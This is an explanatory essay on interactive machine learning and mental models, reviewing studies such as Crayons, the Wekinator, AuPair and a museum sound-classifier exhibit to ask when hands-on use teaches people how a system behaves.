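# Why using an interactive machine-learning system sometimes teaches people how it behaves and sometimes does not

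## What is interactive machine learning, and what counts as understanding a system?

In interactive machine learning, a user repeatedly gives a system examples or corrections, sees the updated system's output and responds to it. Researchers in human-computer interaction took up the idea in the early 2000s as a way for people without training in programming or statistics to build their own classifiers and other learning systems. Because the system changes as they work with it, users need some idea of how it will behave after the next example. Early studies differed on whether people learn this simply by using the system or need someone to explain it to them.

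Many of these systems use supervised learning. Someone collects a training set, which pairs inputs with the outputs they should produce, such as e-mails with the labels "spam" and "not spam", or hand positions with musical pitches. A learning algorithm then fits a model, a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, to those pairs. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) distinguishes classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of labels, from regression, where it is a number. The aim in both cases is generalisation, meaning reasonable outputs for inputs that were not in the training set.

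Traditionally, specialists do this work and the people who want the result wait for it. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) describe a project in which machine-learning practitioners helped biochemists group protein structures. The practitioners computed a grouping, and the biochemists objected in a meeting that two proteins did not belong together, or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters and computed a new grouping for the next meeting. Frustrated with this process, the practitioners eventually wrote algorithms that let a person try many groupings in one sitting.

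Amershi and colleagues distinguish interactive machine learning by its rapid, focused and incremental updates. The model changes immediately after the user's input, and each change is small and affects only a particular aspect of the model. This lets users with little or no expertise steer the model by trial and error. Their most familiar examples are the recommenders of Amazon, Netflix and Pandora, where a like or dislike promptly affects later suggestions. The category is therefore broad, including both a tool that redraws a whole picture after every input and a radio station that plays one more song after every rating.

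Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe the same process as a tight "set-and-check" loop, in which the user adds information and then compares the changed model with what they wanted. They liken it to moving an object with high or variable inertia, where a single push may have little or no effect. Small steps keep a model steerable, but they can leave the user unsure whether a correction did anything.

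### One cycle in Crayons

The term "interactive machine learning" entered human-computer interaction with Crayons, a program by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University. Their aim in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003) was to let interface designers make software that finds a hand or a laser spot in a camera image without first learning image processing.

Suppose the designer wants to track hands. They load a photograph of a hand, define two "crayons" named Skin and Background, and brush a few strokes of each onto the picture. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels, then shows how it classifies every pixel by overlaying semi-transparent colours on the photograph. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labels too much of the picture as background, so the designer brushes Skin over the parts of the hand it missed. The next classifier labels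 most of the hand correctly but also labels some of the background as skin. The designer paints over those errors too, and the third classifier is good enough. Fails and Olsen call this a "paint, view, correct" loop.

The loop works only if the designer does not have to wait, so Fails and Olsen limited retraining to one to three seconds. To meet that limit, they used decision trees, which sort examples through a series of simple tests, and took a shortcut in choosing the tests. The shortcut produced worse trees, but designers could compensate by correcting more often. The program computes about 175 features for each pixel, such as its hue or the summed brightness of the area around it. The training algorithm selects the useful ones, so the designer never has to know that the features exist.

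After brief training, five users tried the program on four problems, working on each until their classifier agreed with a hand-labelled standard on 98% of pixels. The laser spot took them 39 seconds on average, and skin, the hardest problem, took 5 minutes 20 seconds. Users who painted a little between checks of the classifier's output finished sooner than those who painted a lot, and those who tried to outguess the program took longer. Four of the five said they had mainly watched for what the classifier got right and wrong.

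Fails and Olsen timed how long users took to make a good classifier. They did not test what users believed about how it worked, and the design gave users little reason to form a view. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that users of this type of tool can explore the effects of their changes but can reconstruct the model's logic only approximately, from shifts in its behaviour. That makes it hard for them to anticipate which input would help next.

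### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what it does. According to the US National Academies report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (1987), its key feature is that a person can "run" it, trying out an action mentally before choosing one to carry out. Donald Norman, in a chapter of *Mental Models* (1983), observed that people's models are incomplete and unstable, and that their ability to run them is severely limited. The models are usually technically inaccurate too, though in Norman's view they only have to be good enough to reach a workable result.

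A simple spam filter that looks only at words can help distinguish the things a person might know about a system. The filter uses the messages its user has marked to calculate how strongly each word points to spam. For a new message, it adds up the evidence and moves the message to the junk folder if the total passes a threshold.

Functional understanding is knowing what to do to get a result from a system, without knowing how the system produces it. For example, a user may know that marking one newsletter as spam tends to get rid of later issues, and that moving one out of the junk folder tends to bring them back. Structural understanding is knowing what information a system uses and how it turns that information into a decision. For this filter, it would include knowing about the words, the sum and the threshold, and knowing that the sender's address plays no part.

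Much of what people pick up casually is a system's salient behaviour, meaning the regularities in its output that a user can readily notice without seeing its internals. For example, someone who checks their junk folder for a week may notice that messages offering a "free prize" always end up there. This is useful to know, but it does not show how the filter works, because a filter that blocked only certain senders could produce the same pattern if those senders sent all the prize offers.

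Soundness is how accurately a mental model matches the actual system. A model can be sound without being complete. Someone who knows only that the filter goes by words has a sound but incomplete model, whereas an elaborate theory about blocked senders is unsound however detailed it is. An unsound model can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in their proposal for a workshop on mental models in human-AI interaction, give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files listed in ".gitignore", a list of files that version-control software should leave out. The programmer may therefore send sensitive data to an outside company.

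Researchers disagree about how much structural understanding an ordinary user needs. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, argue that it matters most when something goes wrong, because a person can know how to use a computer without knowing how to fix one that will not power on. *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, makes the same distinction between everyday use and breakdowns, and adds that structural models are hard to acquire from use alone. Teso and colleagues would also like users to have a structural model but consider a functional one often sufficient for interacting with a system. The meaning of "mental model" has also changed over the years. The National Academies report reserved the term for knowledge of a system's components and internal processes, and classed memorised commands and general methods as other kinds of knowledge, so by its stricter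 definition many people who use a system well have no mental model of it.

### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly, so they infer it from what a person says or does. Sanchez et al. (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to capture people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models. Results are harder to compare because the methods do not all measure the same thing.

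In a prediction test, participants see new inputs and say what the system will do with them. The scoring is objective, but the score depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. If nine in ten messages in a test of a spam filter are legitimate, a person who always answers "inbox" will score about 90% and may know nothing about the filter.

Researchers can test understanding more directly with comprehension questions. Kulesza and colleagues, for example, described a goal and asked participants which of four actions would serve it best. To distinguish knowledge from guessing, they also asked how many of the four actions participants could rule out. Such questions can cover situations that participants never encountered while using the system, but researchers have to decide beforehand which facts about the system are worth knowing.

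Interviews, thinking aloud during a task, teaching the system back to the researcher, and drawing it give participants more freedom than questionnaires to describe their understanding in their own way. These methods can reveal theories that a questionnaire's writer would not have anticipated. But they favour articulate people, and someone who has never wondered how a filter works may make up an explanation when asked.

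Self-report is the easiest measure to collect. People rate how well they think they understand the system. The rating measures their confidence, and a confident person's understanding may or may not be sound.

Finally, researchers can look at whether people succeed in steering the system, or at how they act while using it. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues for using records of play in games, alongside players' own reports, as evidence of their mental models. Behaviour can show knowledge that people cannot put into words. Success is weaker evidence, though, when people can complete the task without understanding the system. For example, a Crayons user who keeps painting over errors will usually get a good classifier, whatever they believe about how it works.

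Suppose Maria has spent a week marking a shop's daily offers as spam, and her filter is the word-based one described above. She wrongly believes it keeps a list of blocked senders. A researcher shows her ten new messages, six of them offers from the same shop and four of them letters from friends, and she correctly predicts where all ten will go. The offers have stopped reaching her inbox, so she has also steered the system successfully, and she rates her understanding at six out of seven. Then the researcher asks what will happen to an order confirmation from the shop that contains none of the usual sales language. Maria says it will go to junk, but the filter puts it in the inbox. In an interview, she says the filter works by checking its list of blocked senders.

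Researchers who relied on the ten predictions would conclude that a week of use had taught Maria how her filter behaves, while those who relied on the interview would conclude that she had learned nothing true about how it works. Conversely, an engineer who has built such filters could explain the mechanism perfectly but still predict badly for Maria's mailbox because they don't know which messages she has marked.

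### Two meanings of "feedback"

The word "feedback" is confusing in this literature because it can refer to information passing from the system to the user or from the user to the system. Fails and Olsen use "the feedback" in Crayons to mean the classification that the program displays to the designer. Amershi and colleagues, describing the same program, use "corrective feedback" for what users give the learner with their brushes.

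A correction is input from the user meant to change what the system does, such as a new label, a rating or a rule. Pressing "not spam" in an e-mail program is a correction. Outcome feedback is information the user receives about whether the system's decision was right. If a friend calls to ask why the user never answered her e-mail, the call is outcome feedback, because it reveals that the spam filter marked a genuine message as spam.

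People can find out whether a system was right without being able to correct it, as they do every day when they follow a weather forecast. They can also correct a system, for example by rating a song, and never discover what the correction changed. In a full correction loop, the system decides, the user corrects it, the system changes and the user sees the change. Crayons completes this loop within seconds, and because the hand is visible in the photograph, the user can also easily judge whether each new classification is right.

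In 2011 Fiebrink and colleagues reported that musicians who trained gesture recognisers with a program called the Wekinator learned how their systems behaved just by using them. A year later Kulesza and colleagues found no significant gain in the soundness of people's mental models after five days with AuPair, a music recommender that users could correct, and noted the contrast with the earlier result. Both systems accepted corrections, so either some other difference made one easier to learn from, or the two studies measured different kinds of understanding.

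## When has use alone taught people how a system behaves?

The 2011 finding came from people who built musical instruments and gesture recognisers with the Wekinator, a program Rebecca Fiebrink wrote at Princeton University. Fiebrink and colleagues followed seven composers through ten weekly meetings, 21 students through a course assignment, and a professional cellist who wanted a computer to recognise her bow strokes. None of them had much experience with machine learning. Nearly all were happy with the systems they ended up with, and many said they had learned along the way how to get what they wanted.

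### From gesture to sound

A Wekinator user first picks an input device, such as a webcam, a trackpad, a game controller or the motion sensor in a laptop. The program turns the device's readings into a list of numbers and passes them to a model. A classifier's label, such as "gesture 5", might set off a sound, while a regression model's numbers continuously adjust a synthesiser's settings as the musician moves. The composers mostly used synthesis programs with nine or more such settings, and changing one altered the effect of the others. They had found these programs hard to play through on-screen controls.

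To train a model, the musician chooses a sound, makes a gesture and records the two together. After several recordings, the learning algorithm fits a function to the pairs. Suppose she records a low hum with her hand down and a bright buzz with her hand up. Raising her hand will then take the sound from the hum to the buzz, but the sounds in between depend on which function the algorithm fitted, so in practice she finds out what they are by raising her hand and listening.

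If she dislikes what she hears, she can record more examples and retrain. This nearly always took a few seconds or less, so users could alternate quickly between training and listening, just as Crayons users alternated between painting and checking. The students and the cellist retrained their models about four times per task on average. Between trainings, users mostly changed their examples rather than the algorithm.

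The program also offered cross-validation, a standard way to estimate a model's accuracy without trying it out. The computer trains a model on part of the examples, tests it on the rest, repeats this until every example has been used for testing, and averages the scores. The composers never used it. Students ran it an average of once per task but tested their models by gesturing 4.8 times. For the cellist, the averages were 1.8 and 5.4, but she had less choice because the researchers asked her to try out and rate every version.

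Users could therefore see or hear both the inputs and the outputs. They made the examples themselves, chose the labels, and got an immediate response to any gesture they tried. The function connecting inputs to outputs stayed hidden, although the cellist had a partial view of it. She and the researchers built a display that showed how probable the model considered each label. She noticed from the display that three types of stroke, which the model often mislabelled, each produced a distinctive pattern of probabilities. A few lines of code could have turned those patterns into the right labels.

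### What the musicians learned

The students each built two systems, a classifier that triggered sounds and an instrument they could play continuously, and then answered 12 short questions about the process. Ten of the 21 said they had learned to give examples that expressed their intentions more clearly. One advised tilting the motion sensor all the way when recording, because half-tilts were too ambiguous. Another deleted and re-recorded examples until the model could distinguish them. Some had also worked out that each class should have about the same number of examples, which the course had not taught.

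Students also learned what their systems could and could not do. Twelve changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the model failed to learn the ones they had planned or because a new one produced an unexpectedly useful result. Two more students and most of the composers started with no fixed gestures in mind. They trained a model on a few examples, then tried different movements to find ones worth keeping.

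The cellist's approach to giving examples became more sophisticated. For distinctions that she knew were easy to learn, she varied everything else, including the string, the speed and the part of the bow, so that the classifier would work under all those conditions. For hard ones, she held the other factors constant so that the model would not rely on the wrong one. She also discovered a flaw in her own bowing when a classifier kept confusing her spiccato with her ricochet, two strokes in which the bow bounces on the string. Her spiccato was too much like her ricochet. After she corrected her technique, the classifier worked better and the cello sounded better.

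In each case, the musicians gained functional understanding. The students who balanced their classes had learned a rule that machine-learning practitioners also follow, but nothing suggests they knew why an algorithm needs it. Knowing which gestures a neural network will separate also takes much less understanding than knowing how it separates them.

### When playing revealed more than the score

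The cellist rated each version of each classifier from 1 to 10. After the study, Fiebrink and colleagues computed the cross-validation accuracy of every version and compared it with her ratings for the six tasks on which she had trained at least three versions. The versions she rated higher tended to be more accurate for bow speed (a correlation of 0.65) and type of stroke (0.93). For the other four tasks, the versions she rated higher tended to be less accurate, with correlations of −0.44 for the bow's vertical position, −0.50 for whether it was on the string, −0.59 for its horizontal position and −0.74 for its direction.

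Cross-validation tests a classifier on some of the user's examples, held back from training, so any systematic fault in the examples is also in the test. In one early training set for horizontal position, all the examples of one class had the wrong label. An algorithm could easily learn this mistake and score well for reproducing it, but the classifier was useless.

On the other three tasks, the researchers think the cellist had unknowingly varied something else along with the feature she wanted the model to learn. Suppose she had recorded all her down-bows on one string and all her up-bows on another. A model could tell the two apart by the string alone and get a perfect score. It would fail the first time she played a down-bow on the other string, and she would notice at once. If she then recorded both directions on both strings, the problem would become harder and the score might drop,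 even though the model had become more useful.

Some of these correlations may be based on as few as three versions, so their exact sizes are not very informative. The cellist's work with the faulty classifiers is better evidence. She found the faults by playing, repaired them, and finished with a version she rated 10 on all four tasks. She had evidently learned something about each classifier's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. She could not have learned this from cross-validation, because the examples themselves were flawed.

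### How much the Wekinator studies can support

The evidence consists of what users said, what the software logged and what the researchers saw. Nobody asked the musicians to predict the output for a gesture they had not tried, or to explain what the algorithm did with their examples. There was no comparison group, such as one that recorded examples but never heard the results. The students also had a reason to report learning, because part of their grade depended on answering the questions thoughtfully.

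The musicians' success is hard to interpret because many of them could change the goal. A student whose model does not respond to one gesture can pick another, and a composer who gets an unplanned sound can keep it. Some composers valued models that produced sounds they had not imagined, and sometimes added examples specifically to make a model more complex. Their enjoyment of these surprises does not show that they could predict how the models would behave.

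These people also may not have learned from use alone. Fiebrink and colleagues argue that feedback from testing was the users' only means of learning how their actions would affect the system, since the Wekinator had no tutorials or hints. But the composers met for three hours a week and could ask questions about the software, the students had seen a demonstration in class, and the cellist worked alongside the researchers. One of the composers, Dan Trueman, was also a co-author of the study. Fiebrink thanks all seven composers by name in the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Real-time Human Interaction with Supervised Learning Algorithms for Music Composition and Performance* (2011).

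### Learning to steer an agent without explanations

In *Actionable AI*, Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing use on its own. They gave 22 pairs of people half an hour with a game controlled by an AI agent. They showed the player at the keyboard which keys to press, but did not explain how the agent worked or how the controls affected it. The game was a version of cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep moving to balance a pole on top of it. The agent had learned to do this by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward. But its training was incomplete, and it had no information about where the screen ended. Left alone, it lasted about 17 seconds on average before the pole fell or the cart left the screen.

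In each pair, one player could move and resize two circles that affected the cart. The other could see a series of gates, and the cart passed each gate if it was on the correct side of the screen. Neither could see the other's screen, so they had to talk, which let the researchers hear their theories as they formed.

At each step, the agent gives each possible move a preference, m, and the circles give it a weight, c, which depends on their size and distance and on the cart's speed. Apart from some random moves, the cart makes the move with the largest product, m × c. For example, if the preferences are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and the weights are 1 for left and 2 for right, the products are 0.6 and 0.8, so the cart goes right.

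The circles can outweigh the agent's preferences but never change them, so if players moved the circles back to where they had been, the agent behaved as before. Researchers have used the same technique to retrain agents, but these players only steered. Their task was in one respect easier than training a Wekinator model, because the behaviour they were trying to learn did not change while they were learning it.

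Fourteen of the 22 teams met the researchers' standard for good performance, an average of at least one gate passed in a row before losing the pole or the cart. The best team averaged 11.3 gates and the weakest 0.3. Boulard and colleagues also conclude that 20 of the 22 players who controlled the circles gained a working understanding of the system. The same number reported feeling that they had an effect on the cart, which is a weaker claim than understanding the system. At least six of the 20 players credited with understanding must have been on teams that didn't meet the performance standard.

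The scores are also an unreliable guide to understanding. One pair passed 12 gates on their first attempt without changing the circles at all. Once they began to experiment, they never passed more than one gate in a row until their last attempt, when they passed three. The progress of the better teams is more convincing evidence of understanding. Their results typically fell while they tried out different positions for the circles, then improved as they settled on a strategy. One player changed only the circles' sizes, another kept the cart between the circles and moved them across the screen with it, and the most successful player hardly touched the circles, relying mostly on the agent's own swinging movement.

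The high-scoring teams spent about 21 minutes playing, while the others spent 12 or 13 and paused more to talk. More practice may have helped the high-scoring teams understand the game better, but it is equally possible that teams who understood the game had less need to stop.

Many players also described the circles as pushing the cart away, like repelling magnets or gravity in reverse, when in fact the circles attract it. When the cart speeds up towards a nearby circle, the pole tips the other way, and the agent drives the cart back under the pole to keep it from falling. The player therefore sees the cart move away from the circle. "Make the right-hand circle bigger to send the cart left" is a good rule for playing, even though it is part of an unsound account of how the system works. The rule would presumably fail if the agent stopped balancing the pole, because nothing would then drive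 the cart back.

Boulard and colleagues argue that a usable account was more valuable to the players than the true explanation, which might only have confused them. They may well be right about this game. Their results show that people can quickly gain functional understanding of a system that does not learn, without having it explained, provided that it responds immediately to their actions. The results also show that people can do this while gaining little structural understanding.

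### What tests of comprehension found

Unlike the musicians and the cartpole players, the 30 children in *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?* (Hitron, Orlev and colleagues, 2019) took a knowledge test before and after the activity. The children, aged 10 to 13, used a stick containing a motion sensor, connected to a program that could learn to recognise gestures. The study compared three versions of the activity. One group recorded and labelled gestures, tested the recogniser on new ones, and could go back to add more examples. A second group only recorded and labelled gestures. A third only tested a recogniser that the researchers had already trained. In all three versions, the program hid the steps of choosing which sensor readings and which learning algorithm to use.

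Before and after the activity, the researchers showed the children a recogniser for tennis strokes and asked how it worked. They noted which of three requirements for a good training set each child mentioned: many examples, varied examples, and negative examples (movements other than the target). The table shows how many children mentioned each one before and after.

| Idea in the child's explanation | Labelled and tested | Labelled only | Tested only |
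|---|---|---|---|
| Many examples | 1 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Varied examples | 0 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Negative examples | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Only the children who did both improved. Their explanations of a less familiar system, either a self-driving car or a smart speaker, also improved. The number of these ten children who mentioned varied examples for the car or speaker rose from none to five.

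Testing mattered partly because of how the recogniser worked. It compared each new movement with the recorded ones and always chose one of the classes it had. If a child had recorded only circles, the recogniser would answer "circle" even when the stick lay still. A child who tested it would soon notice this and might realise that it also needed examples of other movements, but a child who only recorded circles would get no hint that anything was missing.

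Hitron and colleagues conclude that both steps are necessary and that either one alone produced no learning, but their test supports a narrower claim. The questions covered training data, which the children who only tested the recogniser had never handled. Those children may have learned something about when it failed that the scoring did not measure. The activity was also partly guided. The researchers had designed its three tasks to bring out these three ideas, and they had set prompts for children who got stuck, including a reminder that the device had learned only what they had taught it. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that training and testing together can teach something that neither teaches alone, because it comes from a comparison and the children had to explain the idea in their own words.

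Adults have also shown partial understanding after training a system themselves. Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021), in *How do People Train a Machine?*, asked 12 people to teach a program to recognise sketches while thinking aloud. The program used a deep neural network, a model with many layers of calculation, and learned step by step as each participant gave it drawings. Participants could see their own drawings and how the program's behaviour changed, but they had to guess what happened in between.

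Simple operations on the drawings helped participants understand the recogniser, probably because they could connect a small change in a sketch to a change in the result. Properties inherent in deep neural networks confused them. The order in which participants presented their sketches also mattered, particularly early on. Two people could give the same drawings in a different order and see different behaviour, which makes it harder to learn how the recogniser behaves.

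In a later experiment, reported in *Deep Learning Uncertainty in Machine Teaching* (2022), non-experts trained a classifier to recognise images of cards and then guessed its answers. They were also given a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, which distinguished uncertainty caused by too little training data from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image, such as one with two different cards side by side. Participants who used larger or more varied training sets significantly improved their understanding of uncertainty. Those who let the measure guide their choice of examples became no better at guessing the classifier's answers and did not train it significantly better.

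This fits with the cellist varying her strokes, since a person who tries many kinds of input sees more of what a classifier can do. But the participants chose their own training sets, so the more curious or careful among them may have collected more varied examples and might have understood more anyway.

### A test with members of the public

In *Technical Understanding from IML Hands-on Experience*, Kawabe, Nakao and colleagues (2023) studied a much more mixed group, visitors to a science museum in Tokyo. Families and friends trained a program to tell sounds apart, such as a level-crossing bell and a passing train, with no set goal or time limit. They could see their recordings, the categories they had made, the program's live guesses and a map that placed similar sounds close together. The map showed how the program represented sounds, but not how the classifier decided between categories.

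Sixty-three people, one per group, then answered a short quiz. Of these, 84% correctly identified what an AI model needs in order to learn sounds, and 68% knew what determines a sound's position on the map. When asked how to improve the model's performance, 73% answered correctly, mostly by suggesting more sounds or a wider variety of them.

These are good scores for a casual visit, but Kawabe and colleagues did not test visitors beforehand, so the scores do not show how many could have answered correctly before the visit. About a third of those who took the quiz had already studied or developed AI. They did slightly worse than the rest on all three questions, and the researchers suggest that earlier ideas may have misled them.

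The visitors had also heard the answer to the question about the map during the demonstration at the entrance, when staff explained that the map placed sounds with similar features close together. The researchers accepted "similarity" as a correct answer, so the 68% measures, at least in part, how many people remembered the explanation. Nearly a third answered incorrectly despite having heard it.

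Some visitors developed their own theories. One group wondered why sirens were near musical instruments while trains were near sounds of nature, although sirens and trains are both associated with vehicles. They guessed that distance from the centre of the map was important. The program compared only how the recordings sounded, and the map's axes and centre had no meaning. Another group's theory was more accurate. They had recorded monkey calls and human voices to see whether the two would land close together. When the sounds landed far apart, they suspected background noise in the videos they had recorded from, and reasoned that recordings made in the same room might have landed together.

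Visitors who were more active on the map did not give better answers about it. The researchers grouped visitors into five clusters by how they had used the program. Among those who recorded many sounds and spent much of their time on the map, 42% could say what determined a sound's position, compared with 56% of those who mostly browsed existing sounds and between 73% and 80% in the other three clusters. The clusters were small, and people may have stayed with the map because it puzzled them, so these results do not show that exploring it did any harm. They are evidence against the idea that spending more time with a display of a system's internals is enough to make them clear.

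The visitors felt they had understood more than the quiz could confirm. They rated five statements about their experience on a scale from −2 to 2, and agreed most strongly, at 1.36, that they could understand how an AI model distinguishes sounds. Those with no background in AI agreed more strongly than those with some. But the program did not display this step, and the quiz did not test it. Kawabe and colleagues propose drawing the boundary between a visitor's categories on the map, so that people can see which region belongs to which sound.

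## When has use alone failed to teach them?

Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender called AuPair, whose users took the same test twice, five days apart, rather than once like the museum visitors. Between the tests, they could use AuPair as they pleased and correct it in several ways. Their scores did not change significantly.

### How AuPair chose songs

A listener starts a station in AuPair by naming an artist, and the system plays songs by similar artists from a library of more than 36,000. The listener can rate each song on a five-point scale or say what is wrong with it, for example that it is too mellow and the next song should be more energetic. They can also set general guidelines, such as strongly preferring garage rock or never playing songs from the 1980s.

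The Echo Nest, a music-data service, supplied information about how each song sounded, such as its tempo and loudness, and about the words people used to describe each artist. AuPair treated artists as similar if people described them in similar words. When a listener asked for more of something, the program gave the matching words more weight and looked for artists who fit them.

AuPair weighted words by tf-idf (term frequency-inverse document frequency), a common measure that gives a word more weight if it comes up often for one artist and applies to few others. The usual formula multiplies the word's frequency by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of artists and n is the number to whom the word applies. Suppose "oldies" applied to 1,060 of AuPair's roughly 5,300 artists, and "Merseybeat", a style of 1960s pop from Liverpool, to only 53. N/n would be 5 for "oldies" and 100 for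 "Merseybeat", with natural logarithms of about 1.6 and 4.6. If both words came up equally often for an artist, "Merseybeat" would count almost three times as much.

Kulesza and colleagues use these two words to illustrate why structural understanding should help. Someone who knows that specific words steer the station better than broad ones can correct it with less effort. A listener could discover this from use only by trying both kinds of word and comparing the songs that followed. Listeners could look up what AuPair had recorded about a song, including its "danceability", but it did not show how it had used that information to choose the song.

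### Testing the listeners

Sixty-two people aged 18 to 35 completed the study, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. Thirty people, assigned at random, also had 15 minutes of instruction on how it worked, including tf-idf and the sources of the descriptive words. They and the other 32 spent the same amount of time trying out the program.

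Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which of four actions would best get a station to play more artists similar to the Beatles. Each answer scored +1 if right or −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence value from 1 to 4 based on how many options the participant could rule out. The sum of these was the soundness score, which could range from −24, for someone certain but wrong on every question, to +24, for someone certain and right on every question.

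An invented participant, Elena, might have done as follows:

| Question | Answer | Confidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 4 | +4 |
| 2 | Right | 3 | +3 |
| 3 | Wrong | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | Wrong | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Total | | | +4 |

If Elena gave the same six answers five days later with a confidence of 4 each time, her score would double to +8, even though she had learned nothing. Someone who was mostly wrong would lose points if they grew more confident. A score of zero is slightly better than guessing, because a person who guessed every answer with a confidence of 1 would score −3 on average.

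After the first test, participants had five days to use AuPair on their own. The researchers asked them to listen for at least two hours and create at least three stations. Participants then took the same test again, without having learned which of their first answers were right.

### What five days of use added

People who had the extra tutorial scored significantly higher than the others on both the first and fifth days. The results were nearly identical when the researchers ignored confidence and counted only right and wrong answers. Neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days, so using AuPair had not taught the basic-tutorial group what the others had learned in a quarter of an hour.

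They may still have learned something. Six questions are a coarse measure, and two hours of listening was enough to meet the researchers' request. Participants may have spent much of that time doing something else. They also took the first test after the tutorial and some practice, so their starting scores already reflected anything they had learned in their first minutes with the program.

The basic-tutorial group did become more confident that they understood the recommender. Their average confidence rating rose from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 on the fifth, while the extra-tutorial group's fell from 5.6 to 5.3. The gap between the groups was significant on the first day but not on the last. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that people in the basic-tutorial group had convinced themselves they were right. Some may instead have grown more comfortable with the controls, which could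 reasonably make them more confident but would not show that their mental models had improved.

The researchers also counted how often each person acted to adjust or assess the recommendations. People who did this more tended to improve their soundness scores more in the extra-tutorial group (a correlation of 0.39), but not in the basic-tutorial group (0.01). This may be because trying things out teaches people more once they know what to look for. Someone who has heard about tf-idf can treat a change of wording as an experiment, but without that knowledge they may notice only that they dislike the next song.

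The evidence for this is weak. The count included skipping to the next song and looking up a song's attributes, so it was not a count of corrections. The correlations of 0.39 and 0.01 do not differ significantly, although only the first is significant on its own. With groups of 30 and 32, a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. People also chose how much to act, so those who improved may simply have been more interested. Kulesza and colleagues favour the view that better understanding led to more effective steering, because if the actions had produced the understanding, the basic-tutorial group should have shown the same pattern. That does not follow if people need some explanation before they can learn from what they do.

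The words participants used to describe AuPair suggest that the basic-tutorial group had trouble seeing what their corrections did. Their prominent complaints were that the program was "confusing", "complex" and "ineffective", while the extra-tutorial group more often called it "simplistic" or "annoying". The limited library may have added to the difficulty. One participant complained about the poor song selection, and the researchers acknowledge that some people wanted music AuPair did not have. A listener who asks for a style and does not get it cannot tell whether the program misapplied the request or had nothing suitable to play.

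### How later authors have described the result

People whose soundness scores improved most were significantly more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort. They were also somewhat more satisfied with its playlists, but the relationship narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and improvement in soundness accounted for only 6% of the variation in satisfaction. Amershi and colleagues, who include Todd Kulesza, later reported without qualification that the more participants learned while using the recommender, the more satisfied they were. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI, makes the same unqualified claim.

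The review also concludes from the unchanged scores that good initial instruction can be enough to produce good mental models. The study partly supports this, since the benefit of the extra tutorial lasted five days. But the basic-tutorial group's scores were just as stable at a lower level, so stability alone doesn't show whether the instruction was good. Kulesza and colleagues thought that explanations during use might help further. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, a 2015 paper by some of the same researchers, reported that building explanations into the correction process increased participants' understanding by 52% compared with a traditional system.

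### Six weeks beside an office door

The AuPair users had controls that they may not have understood. An earlier study, *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007), followed people who had no controls at all. The researchers put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen showed how interruptible the manager was, from green (interruptible) to red (not interruptible). For six weeks, eight of the managers' staff walked past these screens while working.

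To build the system, the researchers had spent three months asking each manager once an hour how interruptible they were. Software on each manager's computer recorded keyboard, mouse and window activity, nearby wireless access points and sound. A learning program learned which combinations of these readings best predicted the manager's answers. The four models were between 93.8% and 98.2% accurate in cross-validation. The researchers froze the models before putting up the screens so they could compare the workers' beliefs with a system that stayed the same.

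Half of the workers saw only the colour and its position on the scale. The other half also saw up to three of the readings that had contributed most to the current estimate, described in plain terms such as "talking detected". The researchers interviewed everyone before the screens went up and four more times, about a week apart. They asked what the system could sense, which information mattered most and how the system combined it into an estimate.

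The workers became better at ruling out sensors the system did not use. They named significantly fewer sensors as the weeks went by, so a larger proportion of the ones they named were correct. But they did not identify more of the sensors it did use, naming an average of 2.1 correctly in the first week and 2.0 in the last.

Their reasons for ruling out sensors were not always good. One worker decided that the system had no camera because a camera would be "too Big Brother". She was right, but she had not learned it from the display. Another ruled out sound because the display had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office. The test was sensible but gave the wrong answer, since all four models used sound. Because the estimate combined several readings, one of them could change without visibly changing the colour.

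The workers' accounts of how the system reasoned hardly changed from one interview to the next. Two thought it went through a list of yes-or-no rules, such as whether the manager was on the phone. Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked up how important that activity was. Three thought it compared current activity with a past average, which was closest to the truth. The workers sometimes added or removed a sensor in their accounts, or made up an extra rule to cover a surprising case.

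The eighth worker believed throughout the study that the manager set the display by hand, and doubted that a computer could judge whether someone was free to talk. When the interviewer asked why the display might be red while the manager was available, the worker suggested that the manager had finished what she was doing and had not yet pressed the key. This worker's display also showed the readings behind the estimate, but the worker took them as the manager's justification for the colour she had chosen.

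Showing workers the readings made no significant difference to their ideas about the sensors and did not seem to affect their accounts of the reasoning. Two of the three people with the most accurate type of account had never seen the readings. When workers learned of a new sensor from the display, they had nearly always stopped mentioning it by the following week, except for the sound sensor. But the study had about four people in each group, so it could have detected only a very large benefit. Tullio and colleagues also point out that the display named the readings but did not show how the system combined them or how they related to the training.

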